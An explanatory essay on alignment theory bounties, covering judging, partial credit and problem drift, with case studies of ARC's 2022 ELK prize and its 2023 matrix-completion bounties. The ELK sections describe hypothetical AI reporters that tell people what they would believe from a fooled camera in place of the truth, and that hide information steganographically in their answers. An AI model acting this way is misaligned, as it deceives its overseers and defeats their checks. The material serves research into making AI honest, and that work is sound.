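# Alignment theory bounties: judging answers, partial credit and changing problem statements

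## What a theory bounty is and what its author has to judge

A theory bounty is a cash offer for settling a stated theoretical question. Whoever makes the offer pays once they accept an answer, which may be a proof, a counterexample or, for vaguer questions, a proposal. In AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, several researchers posted such offers between 2022 and 2026. They had usually written the problem themselves, and they also decided whether an answer had earned the money. Someone who does both is an author-judge. The arrangement is quick and cheap, but it depends heavily on how one person interprets the problem they wrote.

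The Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers publish, has a tag page for finished offers called *Bounties (closed)*. The page defines a bounty as payment for a one-off task and notes that people often say "prize" when a competition selects the winner. On the sister site LessWrong, people have paid bounties for useful information, new research and even changing someone's mind.

### Grants, contests and bounties

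A funder offering a bounty pays only if somebody succeeds, whereas a funder giving a grant chooses an applicant in advance and pays for the attempt. *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026), a survey of the research by Challenge Works, which has run over 100 prizes, gives the usual case for bounties, which is that the funder need not guess which applicant is most capable, estimate what the work will cost or prescribe a method. This suits an open mathematical question quite well, because its author can often say what would count as an answer without knowing who will find it or how.

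A bounty shifts the risk of unsuccessful work to the entrants, who can spend a month on it and get nothing. In B. D. Wright's 1983 model of innovation incentives, which the survey summarises, rivals for a large reward may also duplicate each other's work and keep their intermediate findings secret. How far any of this applies to a reward of a few hundred dollars for a theorem is a guess. Challenge Works concedes that even for big technology prizes, the evidence on how they perform is thin and relies on historical case studies.

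A theory bounty also differs from a contest for the best entry by a deadline. Contest judges must rank the entries, and somebody normally wins even if nobody did anything remarkable. A typical theory bounty goes to the first person who meets a fixed standard, and if nobody meets it, the author keeps the money. If the standard is clear, this makes judging easier, because the author never has to compare two entries.

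### The parts of an announcement

Suppose that a researcher called Ana posts the following notice. She and her conjecture are inventions, and the mathematics is deliberately easy.

> I will pay $100 for a proof that for every whole number n there exists a doubling number r that is at least n and less than 2n. A whole number is a non-negative number with no fractional part. The doubling numbers are 1 and every number you can reach by repeatedly doubling it (2, 4, 8, 16 and so on). The proof is rigorous enough if it would satisfy a good school mathematics teacher. Answers are due by 30 June. I may accept a bound somewhat weaker than 2n, at my discretion. I might also pay part of the money for a counterexample.

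The statement is the claim about n and r, and its meaning depends mostly on the phrases "for every" and "there exists". "For every whole number n" means that the claim holds without exception, so a single failing n makes it false. "There exists a doubling number r" means that at least one r works, and r may differ for each n. For n = 5 the number 8 works, and for n = 20 the number 32 does. Reversing the two phrases changes the claim. "There exists a doubling number r such that for every whole number n..." would require one r that works for all n, which is impossible because r would have to be less than 2 (for n = 1) and at least a million (for n = 1,000,000). Mathematicians use this second order when they want to claim that a constant exists. For example, "There exists a number C such that for every n above zero some doubling number is at least n and less than C times n" means that one fixed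 C works for every such n.

The definitions come next, in this example of "whole number" and "doubling number". An outsider has only these and any earlier posts the author links to. The author already knows what she means, so she may not notice that a definition is imprecise.

The bar is what an entrant has to submit to earn the full sum. In Ana's case, that is a proof with the bound 2n. The bar can differ from the statement. For example, another author might pay the same amount for a proof or a refutation, because either would settle the question.

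The standard of rigour determines how complete the argument must be. Ana's schoolteacher is at one extreme, and the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, are at the other. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) requires a solution to appear in a qualifying publication, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win general acceptance among mathematicians. If the solution then merits detailed study, a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the area, examines it, which is more review than a $100 bounty would justify.

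Ana's last two sentences, after the deadline, are discretion clauses, which leave a decision to the author's judgement. Professional bodies use them too. The Clay Mathematics Institute decides at its "sole discretion" whether a solution is complete and whether it answers the official description, and it owes entrants no explanation. But the institute consults a committee and waits for the wider profession to assess the solution, while Ana judges alone.

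### Four decisions after an answer arrives

Ben writes first and proposes doubling the largest doubling number below n. He argues that the result is at least n, because otherwise it would be a larger doubling number below n, and that it is less than 2n, because it is twice a number smaller than n.

Ben's answer is nearly correct. It doesn't cover n = 1, because there is no doubling number below 1 for him to double. He can fix that in a line, since r = 1 is at least 1 and less than 2. Ana has to decide whether a gap that any reader could fill counts against him, and her sentence about the schoolteacher gives her some help.

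A computer could help her with this decision. In Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, a small core program called the kernel checks every step. But as *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains, the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement it was given. A person still has to judge whether that statement matches the intended problem and decide how much to pay for a near miss.

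The author has to judge whether an answer addresses the problem as written. Carla points out that Ana's definition allows n = 0, in which case r would have to be at least 0 and less than 0, which is impossible. One exception is enough to refute a "for every" claim, so Carla has refuted the conjecture as posted, and Ben cannot have proved it, with or without the patch.

Judging the answers against the problem as meant reverses the verdicts. Ana wanted to know how far apart the doubling numbers are, and zero has no bearing on that. Ben's patched argument settles the question for every n above zero. Carla's counterexample refutes the claim as written but not the one Ana intended.

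*Formal Conjectures* (2026) counts slips of this kind in a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, whose maintainers have corrected 291 that did not match what someone intended. One definition of how fast a group grows required an inequality to hold for every natural number n, and the maintainers changed it to require this only for n greater than 0. Most of the 291 faults arose in translation into Lean, which a bounty in plain English does not need. The 39 that came from the original informal text are a closer comparison, and 23 of those arose because the text left conventions unstated. The maintainers also run automated provers over the collection, and when they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find faulty wording. An author-judge who receives a surprisingly short answer to a supposedly hard question should probably reread the question first.

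If a bounty is judged by what its author meant, only the author can say what that was. Ana saves money if she remembers her intention in a way that excludes Carla, and even if Ana is honest, Carla cannot check. The Clay Mathematics Institute deals with this by tying eligibility to the official problem description, so a paper on a closely related question does not count, however good it is. Its rules also cover cases like Carla's. If the problem survives a counterexample once it is reformulated or a special case is removed, the institute may pay the counterexample's author a small award from other funds instead of the million-dollar prize. The institute again has sole discretion over the amount.

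Partial credit is payment of part of a prize for an answer that does not fully meet the stated bar. Carla might get some under Ana's last sentence. Dev's case is harder. Suppose he is the only entrant, and he correctly proves that for every n above zero some doubling number is at least n and less than 4n. Whether 4n counts as only "somewhat weaker" than 2n depends on what Ana wanted the result for. If she only needs r to stay in proportion to n, then 4 is as good as 2, and she might reasonably pay in full. If she has a computer memory with room for 2n items, Dev's theorem is of no use to her. Dev can't tell from the notice which of these she needs.

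### Restating the toy problem

Ana will want to repair her conjecture. She can restrict it to whole numbers greater than zero, or she can keep zero and loosen the upper bound on r to 2n + 1, so that r = 1 works for n = 0. Both versions are true and handle Carla's example, but they are different claims, so Ana has to choose between them.

Problem drift is any change to the statement, the definitions or the standard of judging after the announcement. Ana's first repair is a mild case, since it gives Ben the problem he thought he was solving. But suppose she had also tightened the bound from 2n to 1.5n. Ben's proof would then no longer be enough, through no fault of his own. The new conjecture would also be false, because for n = 5 the candidates are 5, 6 and 7, and none of them is a doubling number.

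According to Challenge Works, a prize's rules need to be flexible enough for the organiser to handle the unexpected, but the prize loses legitimacy if they change too often, and entrants who think the criteria have become subjective may leave. Ana can avoid most of this damage by dating her correction and judging Carla's answer by the wording Carla read.

### Measuring information with two coins

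Whole numbers are enough to show the decisions a bounty's author has to make, but several alignment bounties concern probability distributions. The conjecture in the main example below, the natural latents bounty of April 2025, is about quantities from information theory. Witten's *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (2018) derives most of the formulas needed, but uses S for entropy where alignment researchers tend to use H.

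A box holds two pairs of coins. In one pair each coin lands heads nine times in ten, and in the other each coin lands tails nine times in ten. Somebody picks a pair at random, tells nobody which, and tosses both coins. Call the results X and Y, and call the chosen pair Z. The four possible outcomes have these probabilities:

| | Y heads | Y tails |
|---|---|---|
| X heads | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| X tails | 0.09 | 0.41 |

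Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable whose possible values have probabilities p, it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where Σ stands for a sum over all the values. It is zero when one value is certain. Each coin taken alone lands heads half the time, so H(X) = H(Y) = 1 bit. Applied to the four cells of the table, the same formula gives H(X,Y) = 1.68 bits. That is less than 2, because the coins tend to agree.

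Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, about one variable after somebody has seen another:

H(Y|X) = H(X,Y) − H(X) = 1.68 − 1 = 0.68 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which the uncertainty fell, or how much either coin reveals about the other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y) = 0.32 bits.

It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

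The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how badly one set of probabilities, Q, stands in for the true set, P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p log₂(p/q).

Witten motivates it with an observer who trusts a theory Q while nature follows P: the larger the divergence, the fewer observations it takes to expose the error. Let Q be the theory that the two coins have nothing to do with each other, which gives every cell a probability of 0.25. Then

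D(P‖Q) = 0.82 × log₂(0.41/0.25) + 0.18 × log₂(0.09/0.25) = 0.32 bits.

This is the mutual information again, because mutual information always equals the KL divergence from the true joint probabilities to those that would hold if the variables were independent. After 100 repetitions, with a fresh choice of pair each time, typical results are about four billion (2 to the power 32) times more probable under P than under Q.

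KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping P and Q can change it. In the same example, the swap gives 0.38 bits. If Q gives probability zero to something that can happen, D(P‖Q) is infinite. This would be true of a theory that the coins always agree, if they can in fact differ.

Conditional mutual information is what two variables still reveal about each other once a third is known:

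I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) + H(Y|Z) − H(X,Y|Z).

Once an observer knows which pair came out of the box, each coin has 0.47 bits of uncertainty left and the two together have 0.94, so I(X;Y|Z) = 0. The coins tended to agree only because they came from the same pair. Conditioning can also increase mutual information. The results of tossing two ordinary fair coins are independent, but once an observer knows whether they match, either result determines the other, so the conditional mutual information is 1 bit.

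The same tool measures how much the second coin adds to what the first revealed about the pair, which is I(Y;Z|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z) = 0.68 − 0.47 = 0.21 bits. If a theorem required the first coin to reveal everything about Z that both coins reveal, this example would miss the requirement by 0.21 bits. Such a shortfall is an error, which mathematicians usually write as ε.

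## The ELK prize of 2022: paying for proposals that the judge can still break

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's research group, offered prizes for ideas on a problem it had been unable to solve. Unlike Ana's notice, which promised money for an answer that holds up, ARC promised it for proposals that its researchers could refute, as long as the refutation had to be new. Partial credit was therefore the usual way to win, and ARC had to come up with the refutations as well as judge the proposals.

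### The diamond and the camera

Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, summarized the problem in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022). A diamond sits in a vault, and an AI system operates the traps and other controls that should stop a robber. The AI's developers want to train it to tell the truth about whether a robber took the diamond.

In ARC's version, the system has two parts, a predictor and a reporter. The predictor takes the start of a security video and predicts what will happen next. Predicting well may require keeping track of things that never appear on camera, such as a thief leaving with the diamond while hidden from the camera by a fake picture. ARC calls this latent knowledge. The reporter reads the predictor's internal state, a long list of numbers, and answers questions in ordinary language. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means training the reporter to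 answer honestly. ARC limits the problem to "straightforward" questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and the predictor already has it.

People train the reporter on cases that they can judge for themselves, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A direct translator converts the relevant part of the predictor's state into an answer. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as the answer. They come apart only when the video would fool a person. Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, they would answer as follows:

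| What happens | What the camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief hacks the camera and takes it | A diamond | Yes | No |

If the hack is good enough, the trainers can't label the second case correctly, because it looks just like the first to them. They need some other reason to expect training to produce the direct translator.

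### How ARC breaks a proposal

ARC treats the research as a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a situation in which that training would produce the wrong reporter. Suppose the builder penalises complicated reporters, hoping that simulating a human is more complicated than translating. The breaker replies that the predictor might represent the vault as billions of moving atoms. Finding a diamond among them could take a longer program than imitating a person who looks at a picture, in which case the penalty would favour the human simulator.

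ARC calls a reply of this kind a counterexample. The contest announcement, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, defines the breaker's task as describing a concrete "way the world could be" in which the strategy fails. The breaker doesn't have to build such a predictor or prove that training would lead to one. Anyone can check Carla's refutation of Ana's conjecture by substituting 0 into the inequality, but ARC's breaker tells a story, and somebody has to judge whether it is coherent and whether the failure in it is clear.

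ARC accepted that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". It wanted a strategy for which it could think of no counterexample, so it set no lower limit on how probable a counterexample had to be. In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one reader asked whether even an exponentially unlikely counterexample would rule out a proposal. Another raised a similar point in the public discussion and was told that the builder had to argue convincingly that training would definitely not find the bad reporter.

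To make the stories more precise, ARC usually supposes that the predictor and the human each use a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable depends on some of the others with given probabilities. It listed nine properties that make ELK hard. For example, translating between the two nets may take an arbitrarily large amount of computation, the predictor may compute what a person will believe before it computes the truth, and a thief may tamper with the camera so thoroughly that no later action reveals the tampering. Entrants had to submit a proposal that worked in a situation with all nine properties, or argue that some of them were impossible or contradicted each other.

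### The offer and the outcome

An entry that cleared the bar would earn $5,000. ARC described the bar in two slightly different ways. The breaker would have to "specify something new about the test case", and the strategy had to be one that "requires a new counterexample". ARC reserved $50,000 for a proposal that it hadn't considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. It offered amounts in between for promising ideas it already knew and for proposals that came with novel counterexamples, so entrants could earn money by refuting their own ideas.

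ARC kept broad discretion over the prizes and warned that the rules weren't fully precise. But it invited entrants to email a rough outline, and promised to try to tell them whether it qualified or which issue it still had to address. A similar offer would have helped Dev, who couldn't tell from Ana's notice whether 4n was good enough.

The standard could rise during the contest. If several people sent similar ideas, ARC might post the idea with a counterexample, which every later entry would also have to survive. ARC had already done something similar with four people's earlier proposals, paying them between $1,000 and $5,000 each and adding the relevant counterexamples to the list. One of the four estimated that they would have been about half as likely to think of the idea without a comment by another researcher, Scott Viteri. They recalled under *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that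 they had suggested ARC give Viteri a quarter of the money, and they believed ARC had done so.

Raising the standard in this way is problem drift, but a fairly harmless kind, because ARC announced it beforehand and applied it only to later entries. The closing date was less predictable. ARC planned to take entries until the end of January but kept the option of stopping earlier, and one reader said this made them hesitate to invest the time. The worry was reasonable, given that Karnofsky later estimated he had spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest. ARC eventually moved the deadline to 15 February.

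ARC wrote the problem and judged the entries, and it named no outside panel. Its board members were ineligible for prizes, including Karnofsky, whose proposals would otherwise have earned $15,000, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*.

ARC judged the entries that arrived before 14 January separately. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 distinct proposals from 25 people, with $70,000 awarded to eight of them. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives the final figures as 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Excluding the honourable mentions, the 32 prizes came to $250,000, an average of about $7,800 each.

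Nobody won $50,000. ARC was pleased with the number and quality of the entries, and some contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches ARC had also considered, and it admitted it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

### Three ideas that won although ARC broke them

The most popular winning idea was to train a reporter whose answers are useful to another AI system. ARC credited 16 people or teams with it, more than with all the other winning ideas it listed combined. In the usual version, an auxiliary model uses the reporter's answers to estimate the numbers inside the predictor, and the reporter earns a reward when the estimates are good. A direct translator's answers should help the auxiliary model more than a human simulator's, because they depend on what has really happened and not only on what the camera shows.

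ARC's first reply was steganography, hiding a message inside an innocent one. A reporter could give the human simulator's answers and encode extra information in their wording. Better entries prevented this by allowing only a few possible answers, or by requiring the answers to be consistent with each other. ARC's next counterexample was harder to rule out. Many different worlds are consistent with what a person sees on the video, so the reporter could describe one of them consistently and encode information in which one it chose. ARC's simplest example was a question about what is happening on the dark side of the moon, whose answer has no bearing on any other. Entrants could exclude questions that remote, but when somebody may have tampered with the camera, the video also leaves much about the vault itself uncertain.

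ARC did not know whether a reporter could do this efficiently in general, but to break the proposals it had to assume that a reporter could in some cases. It called this "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world", and paid for the proposals because breaking them required it.

Sam Marks won $20,000 in the first round, and the final results credit him with the idea of requiring the reporter to be continuous. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, showing the diamond still in the room. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, and half as long on each attempt after that. By the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up entirely between two frames. This attempt differs very little from the ninth, and a direct translator would report both thefts. A human simulator would report the first nine thefts, then say the diamond was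 safe on the tenth attempt. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes only a little.

The counterexample is a predictor that represents the world as a set of sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely alters the sentences but greatly changes what they describe, so an honest reporter's answers would also have to change abruptly. One could require the predictor to learn a smoother representation, but ARC doubted that one always exists. It also pointed out that a small change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change where the ball is a few seconds later. ARC had not seen a definition of continuity that avoids these problems, but it left open the possibility that somebody would find one.

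Another winning idea, proposed by Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer among others, was to compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. A separate model reduces the state to a summary that still lets the reporter answer many questions but doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the video. This makes it hard for the reporter to work out what a person watching the video would believe.

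ARC answered that the compressor could simulate the human, work out what a person would conclude from the video, and write down those conclusions in the shortest possible code. The summary would contain the human's mistakes and leave out everything else, which makes it shorter than an honest one. The obvious way to do this requires listing every possible world, and ARC conceded that it was unclear whether the counterexample was computationally feasible. Some settings allow approximations that need less computation, but relying on them is a further pessimistic assumption, so this idea also won a prize.

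ARC could use counterexamples that might not exist, which would refute nothing in mathematics, because it was asking whether a strategy came with a convincing argument for its safety. A plausible gap is enough to make such an argument unconvincing. The three replies are not equally strong, though. A predictor that stores sentences is easy to imagine, but the dishonest compressor might need more computation than anyone could give it.

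### Honourable mentions and the edge of the bar

ARC's announcement had not offered anything for entries that fell short. ARC added honourable mentions as another level of partial credit, mainly for good versions of ideas that failed on a counterexample it regarded as already available.

One group of entries rewarded reporters for giving more varied answers, because a direct translator distinguishes between worlds that look the same on camera. A reporter could earn that reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers and describing any world that fits the video. This counterexample was already on ARC's list, so the best entries in the group got $1,000.

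Entries that could be defeated by simple steganography also got an honourable mention, though the two descriptions of the bar gave different results for them. Hiding messages in the wording of an answer was not among the nine properties, so it was arguably a new counterexample. But ARC judged these entries by whether the breaker had to specify anything new about the test case, and the breaker did not, because ARC believed that such channels are essentially always available.

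ARC also had to decide when two counterexamples are the same. Several entries penalised a reporter for using too many of the numbers inside the predictor. The counterexample was that working out what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer of these numbers than working out what is true. This had the same structure as an older counterexample but was not technically the same, and ARC called it "a little bit ambiguous" whether such entries deserved a prize. ARC mostly avoided having to decide, because most of these entries had other ingredients that required a more complex counterexample to break.

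ARC wrote that it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls", that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that it had no doubt made mistakes it did not have time to correct. It also told unsuccessful entrants that the lack of a prize was not a consistent signal about the value of their proposal.

### Entrants who disagreed

Several people argued with ARC in public, and their arguments are a reasonable test of the contest's format. One argument concerned entries that tried to recognise a human simulator by checking whether another model could easily adapt it to predict human behaviour. ARC had replied that the simulator might be obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that nobody could reuse its parts. An entrant objected that the strongest known kind of scrambling takes far too long to be practical, citing an estimate of 10²⁷ years for a circuit that multiplies two-bit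 numbers. ARC answered that if such scrambling is possible, it should make a program larger only by a constant factor, while the gap between simulating a human and translating honestly can be as large as the breaker likes. The entrant still expected scrambling to fail in practice, but granted that the counterexample was good enough under the contest's rules.

Another dispute was about competitiveness. An entrant suggested rewarding the predictor for using concepts that people can recognise, so that a researcher looking inside it would find parts corresponding to diamonds and robbers. The reply, in the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, was that the best predictor might be incomprehensible, and that a developer who insisted on a comprehensible one could lose to a competitor who didn't. The entrant asked why the same objection wouldn't defeat every proposal, since they all add some expense.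 The answer was that the reporter might cost a tenth as much to train as the predictor, so even doubling its cost would be tolerable, but restricting the predictor could make the whole system much worse. The distinction is sensible, but an entrant who had read only the nine properties could easily have missed it.

The most awkward case for ARC involved an entrant who had won a prize for one proposal and an honourable mention for another. The second proposal was to train a model that starts from a question and an answer and generates the predictor's internal state. To answer a question about an actual state, one compares the possible answers using Bayes' rule:

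P(answer | question, state) ∝ P(answer | question) × P(state | question, answer).

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and the last factor is the probability that the model would generate this state from that answer. The entrant expected training to favour honesty because mapping the word "diamond" directly to the representation of a diamond takes less computation than first working out every scene that would make a person say "diamond".

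The entrant wrote that neither randomised answers nor steganography would break this. A researcher at ARC raised several objections, then realised that he had been looking at a different entry by the same person. He agreed that the approach seemed more promising than the ones steganography defeats, but sketched another counterexample. The model might generate the state piece by piece, starting with what the camera shows. Once those pieces revealed undetectable tampering, the model would treat the human's answer as probably wrong and stop relying on it, in exactly the cases where the answer matters. The researcher thought the counterexample would work but said that he had not yet described it formally.

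If that was a new counterexample, the proposal had met the bar for $5,000. This is arguable, because ARC compared it to one already on the list. Little money was at stake either way, because ARC paid each entrant mainly for their best proposal. But the exchange shows that the error that matters in this format is wrongly deciding that an old counterexample applies, because the entrant then loses the prize. In this contest, nobody else could overrule ARC. If ARC instead invents a new counterexample and gets it wrong, the entrant still wins a prize, because the proposal was at least hard to break.

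There is little reason to suspect ARC of inventing refutations to save money. It paid for broken proposals, said that a major purpose of the contest was to support people learning the problem, and added an award it had never promised. Haste was a more realistic risk, because a few researchers had to read 197 proposals and decide which counterexamples defeated which proposals.

*Can you be Not Even Wrong in AI Alignment?*, by an outsider, makes a more basic complaint, that ARC seemed to forbid assumptions about how the AI system is built but then discussed Bayes nets, which are such an assumption. ARC had explained in its announcement that Bayes nets were only one convenient test case. The writer remained convinced that the problem cannot be solved until somebody specifies more about the system.

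The contest did not settle that question. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote afterwards that the group had mostly ruled out a simple trick, and he put the chance of a full worst-case solution at perhaps one in three. ARC later published a paper on the open problem of formalising the presumption of independence, which it described as central to its approach to ELK. In 2023 it offered another bounty, this time for answering a mathematical question.

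### A $1,000 prize for writing about a philosophical claim

While ARC was collecting entries, a smaller contest on LessWrong gave its judge even more discretion. Chris Leong had argued that counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened if something had been different, make sense only to someone already thinking in counterfactuals. He offered $1,000 for the best post about this possible circularity. An entry could draw out the consequences for decision theory, evaluate the arguments for and against the idea, or review the philosophical literature.

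Leong was judging essays about his own thesis, but he did not require entrants to agree with it. In the comments on *$1000 USD prize Circular Dependency of Counterfactuals*, one entrant wrote that he thought the thesis was wrong and planned to enter under the heading for evaluating arguments. Leong confirmed there that an entry could set out the reasons for believing in the circularity and argue that all of them fail.

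Another reader was less sure that disagreement would be judged fairly. He rejected Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which someone has already predicted your choice, as a test of theories in this area. He suspected that this meant nothing he wrote could count as usefully engaging with the question. ARC could at least answer such a complaint by describing a situation in which the proposal fails, but Leong had no comparable way to show that an essay had missed the point.

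In April 2022 Leong announced that the money had gone to a user called tailcalled for a post titled *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*. Since the prize was for the best post, he could choose a winner without deciding whether counterfactuals are circular.

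## Two bounties of May 2023: matrix completion and channel capacity

In May 2023 ARC offered $5,000 for answering either of two mathematical questions, and would pay the same for a proof of "no" as for a proof of "yes". The same month John Wentworth, a researcher interested in features of the world that different observers can agree on, offered $500 for a description of the best way to send information through an unusual channel. Both problems were defined exactly, and any expert could check an answer to ARC's questions, but only Wentworth could decide whether a description was good enough.

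### Filling in a table of numbers

A matrix is a table of numbers. A symmetric n × n matrix M is positive semidefinite, or PSD, if vᵀMv is never negative, whatever list of n numbers v contains. For a two-by-two matrix with ones on the diagonal and b in the other two places, and with v = (x, y),

vᵀMv = x² + 2bxy + y².

If b is 0.5, this equals (x + 0.5y)² + 0.75y², which is never negative, so the matrix is PSD. If b is 2, then x = 1 and y = −1 give −2, so the matrix isn't PSD. In general, the matrix is PSD exactly when b is from −1 to 1. Completing a matrix means filling in its missing entries, so if b were missing, any number in that range would give a PSD completion.

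Larger matrices can lack a PSD completion for less obvious reasons. Every n-by-n PSD matrix is a table of dot products between n arrows. If the diagonal entries are all 1, each arrow has length 1 and every other entry is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. A four-by-four matrix of this kind has no PSD completion if the entries for arrows 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4 are all 1 and the entry for 1 and 4 is 0. The first three entries mean that all four arrows coincide, but the last means that arrows 1 and 4 are at right angles.

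ARC's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* contained these two questions:

- **Question 1.** You receive m entries of an n × n matrix, among them the whole diagonal. Can an algorithm decide, in time Õ(nm), whether real numbers exist for the other entries that make the matrix symmetric and PSD?
- **Question 2.** You receive an n × n matrix A and a set of m entries of AAᵀ, where m grows at least in proportion to n. Can an algorithm find, in time Õ(nm), some PSD matrix with the same values in those m places?

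Õ(nm) means that the running time grows no faster than n times m, ignoring logarithmic factors. AAᵀ is the table of dot products between the rows of A, so it is PSD and Question 2 always has a solution. The difficulty is finding one quickly. Each entry of AAᵀ takes about n multiplications to calculate, so m entries take about nm, and ARC wanted to fill in the rest of the matrix in almost no extra time. If n is 10,000 and m is 50,000, nm is 500 million, while calculating all of AAᵀ by the schoolbook method takes about a trillion multiplications.

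ARC was looking for heuristic estimators, algorithms that estimate quantities such as the variance of a neural network's output from incomplete arguments. The quantity vᵀAAᵀv is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative for any v, and ARC hoped the estimate would have the same property. If an estimator has only m entries of AAᵀ, guaranteeing this amounts to finding a PSD completion.

### Paying for a yes or a no

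ARC would pay $5,000 for either a fast enough algorithm or "a lower bound under any hardness assumption that has appeared in the literature". A lower bound shows that no algorithm can be as fast as the question asks. Computer scientists can rarely prove one outright, so they usually assume that some other problem is hard and show that a fast algorithm for the problem they are studying would also give a fast one for the hard problem. For Question 1, ARC named two such hard problems, multiplying full matrices and testing whether a full matrix is PSD. In the comments on *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, one reader doubted that these are equally hard, because a PSD test gives a single yes or no and a matrix product contains n² numbers. Entrants didn't need to settle this, since ARC would accept a lower bound based on either problem.

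This rule settled in advance some questions that someone judging their own bounty might otherwise decide after seeing the answer. ARC couldn't pay less for a negative result because it found it less interesting, as Ana could after writing that she "might also pay part of the money for a counterexample". ARC didn't have to decide whether an entrant's assumption was plausible, as long as it had appeared in the literature. It also didn't need to guess whether the result would be positive or negative.

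ARC still had some discretion. It expected solutions to be about as clear and easy to verify as a paper at STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference. It might reject an entry that it still couldn't understand after asking for more detail, and after more than five incorrect entries it might raise its standard to save time. It would also consider smaller prizes for partial progress, or for anything that helped it solve the problem or realise that it should give up.

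Under the rule, some algorithms would also settle the question neither way, because of how ARC treated precision. A matrix is PSD when none of its eigenvalues is negative. Eigenvalues describe how much a matrix stretches space in certain directions, and in the two-by-two example they are 1 + b and 1 − b. ARC let an algorithm treat a matrix as PSD if no eigenvalue was below −ε, so with ε = 0.01, b = 1.001 would pass. But the running time could depend on ε only through logarithms. For an ε of one millionth, a logarithmic factor is about 20, while a factor of 1/ε is a million. An algorithm whose running time included a factor of 1/ε would therefore not establish a yes, but it would not show that the answer was no either.

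### Corrections, errors and a looser target

The version that Christiano posted on 3 May, under the name paulfchristiano, did not mention the diagonal. A reader asked whether entrants could assume that it was known. The reply was that they could, because one can make an unknown diagonal entry as large as one likes and so ignore its row and column. Another reader produced a counterexample:

| | |
|---|---|
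| ? | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |

Deleting the first row and column leaves a single 0, which is PSD. But no value for the question mark makes the full matrix PSD, because x = 1 and a sufficiently negative y give a negative result. ARC's tolerance arguably covers this case, since setting the question mark to 1,000 raises the lower eigenvalue to about −0.001. Jacob Hilton had suggested the same fix for a similar three-by-three example. ARC preferred not to think about such corner cases and added "including the diagonal" to Question 1.

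This was a sensible fix, but even a small restriction on the inputs favours people looking for an algorithm over people trying to prove a lower bound, because an algorithm has fewer inputs to handle and a lower bound can't use the ones ARC excluded. There is no sign that anyone had been relying on an unknown diagonal entry.

One commenter claimed that Question 1 was very likely NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. A proof would have earned the full prize. As evidence, the commenter cited *Complexity of the positive semidefinite matrix completion problem with a rank constraint* (Eisenberg-Nagy et al., 2012), which proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a matrix has a PSD completion of rank at most k, for any fixed k of 2 or more. The rank is the number of dimensions the arrows need, and ARC's question puts no limit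 on it. The commenter withdrew the claim after reading the proof more closely. Another comment noted that semidefinite programming, a standard optimisation method, can decide the question in polynomial time, which is too slow for ARC's purpose but would be astonishing for an NP-hard problem.

The tolerance matters here too. Laurent wrote in *Polynomial Instances of the Positive Semidefinite and Euclidean Distance Matrix Completion Problems* (2000) that nobody knew whether the exact problem belongs to NP, the class of problems where a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes" answer.

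Som Bagchi and a co-author, evidently Jacob Stavrianos, had a better objection. They doubted that the running time could depend only logarithmically on ε. One natural way to complete a matrix is to write zero in every gap and then check whether the smallest eigenvalue is negative. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by this matrix takes little computation per step, because most entries are zero, but the number of steps grows as a power of 1/ε. Repeatedly squaring the matrix takes far fewer steps, but the squares fill up with nonzero entries, so each step requires a full matrix multiplication. They pointed out that this suggests a difficulty but doesn't prove one, since a cleverer method might avoid the tradeoff.

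ARC came to agree with them. It extended the original three-month deadline to the end of September and announced in the comments that it would award a prize for an algorithm with running time O(mn/ε). The algorithm would only have to distinguish matrices with no PSD completion from those with a completion whose smallest eigenvalue is at least ε times its largest. For matrices in between, it could give either answer. ARC still welcomed lower bounds. This problem drift favoured entrants, but people already put off by the logarithm would have had to read the comments to learn of it. ARC also said that it didn't expect new submissions to win and wouldn't recommend starting.

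A later commenter solved Question 2 for the case where the diagonal doesn't have to match. For each required entry outside the diagonal, the method copies the two-by-two principal submatrix of AAᵀ that contains it into a matrix of zeros, then adds these matrices. The sum is PSD and has the right values in the required entries outside the diagonal. But if AAᵀ is a three-by-three matrix of ones and all the entries outside the diagonal are required, the diagonal of the sum is 2, 2, 2 instead of 1, 1, 1. Larger diagonal entries make it easier for a matrix to be PSD, so dropping the diagonal requirement removed most of the difficulty.

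### Three prizes and a late paper

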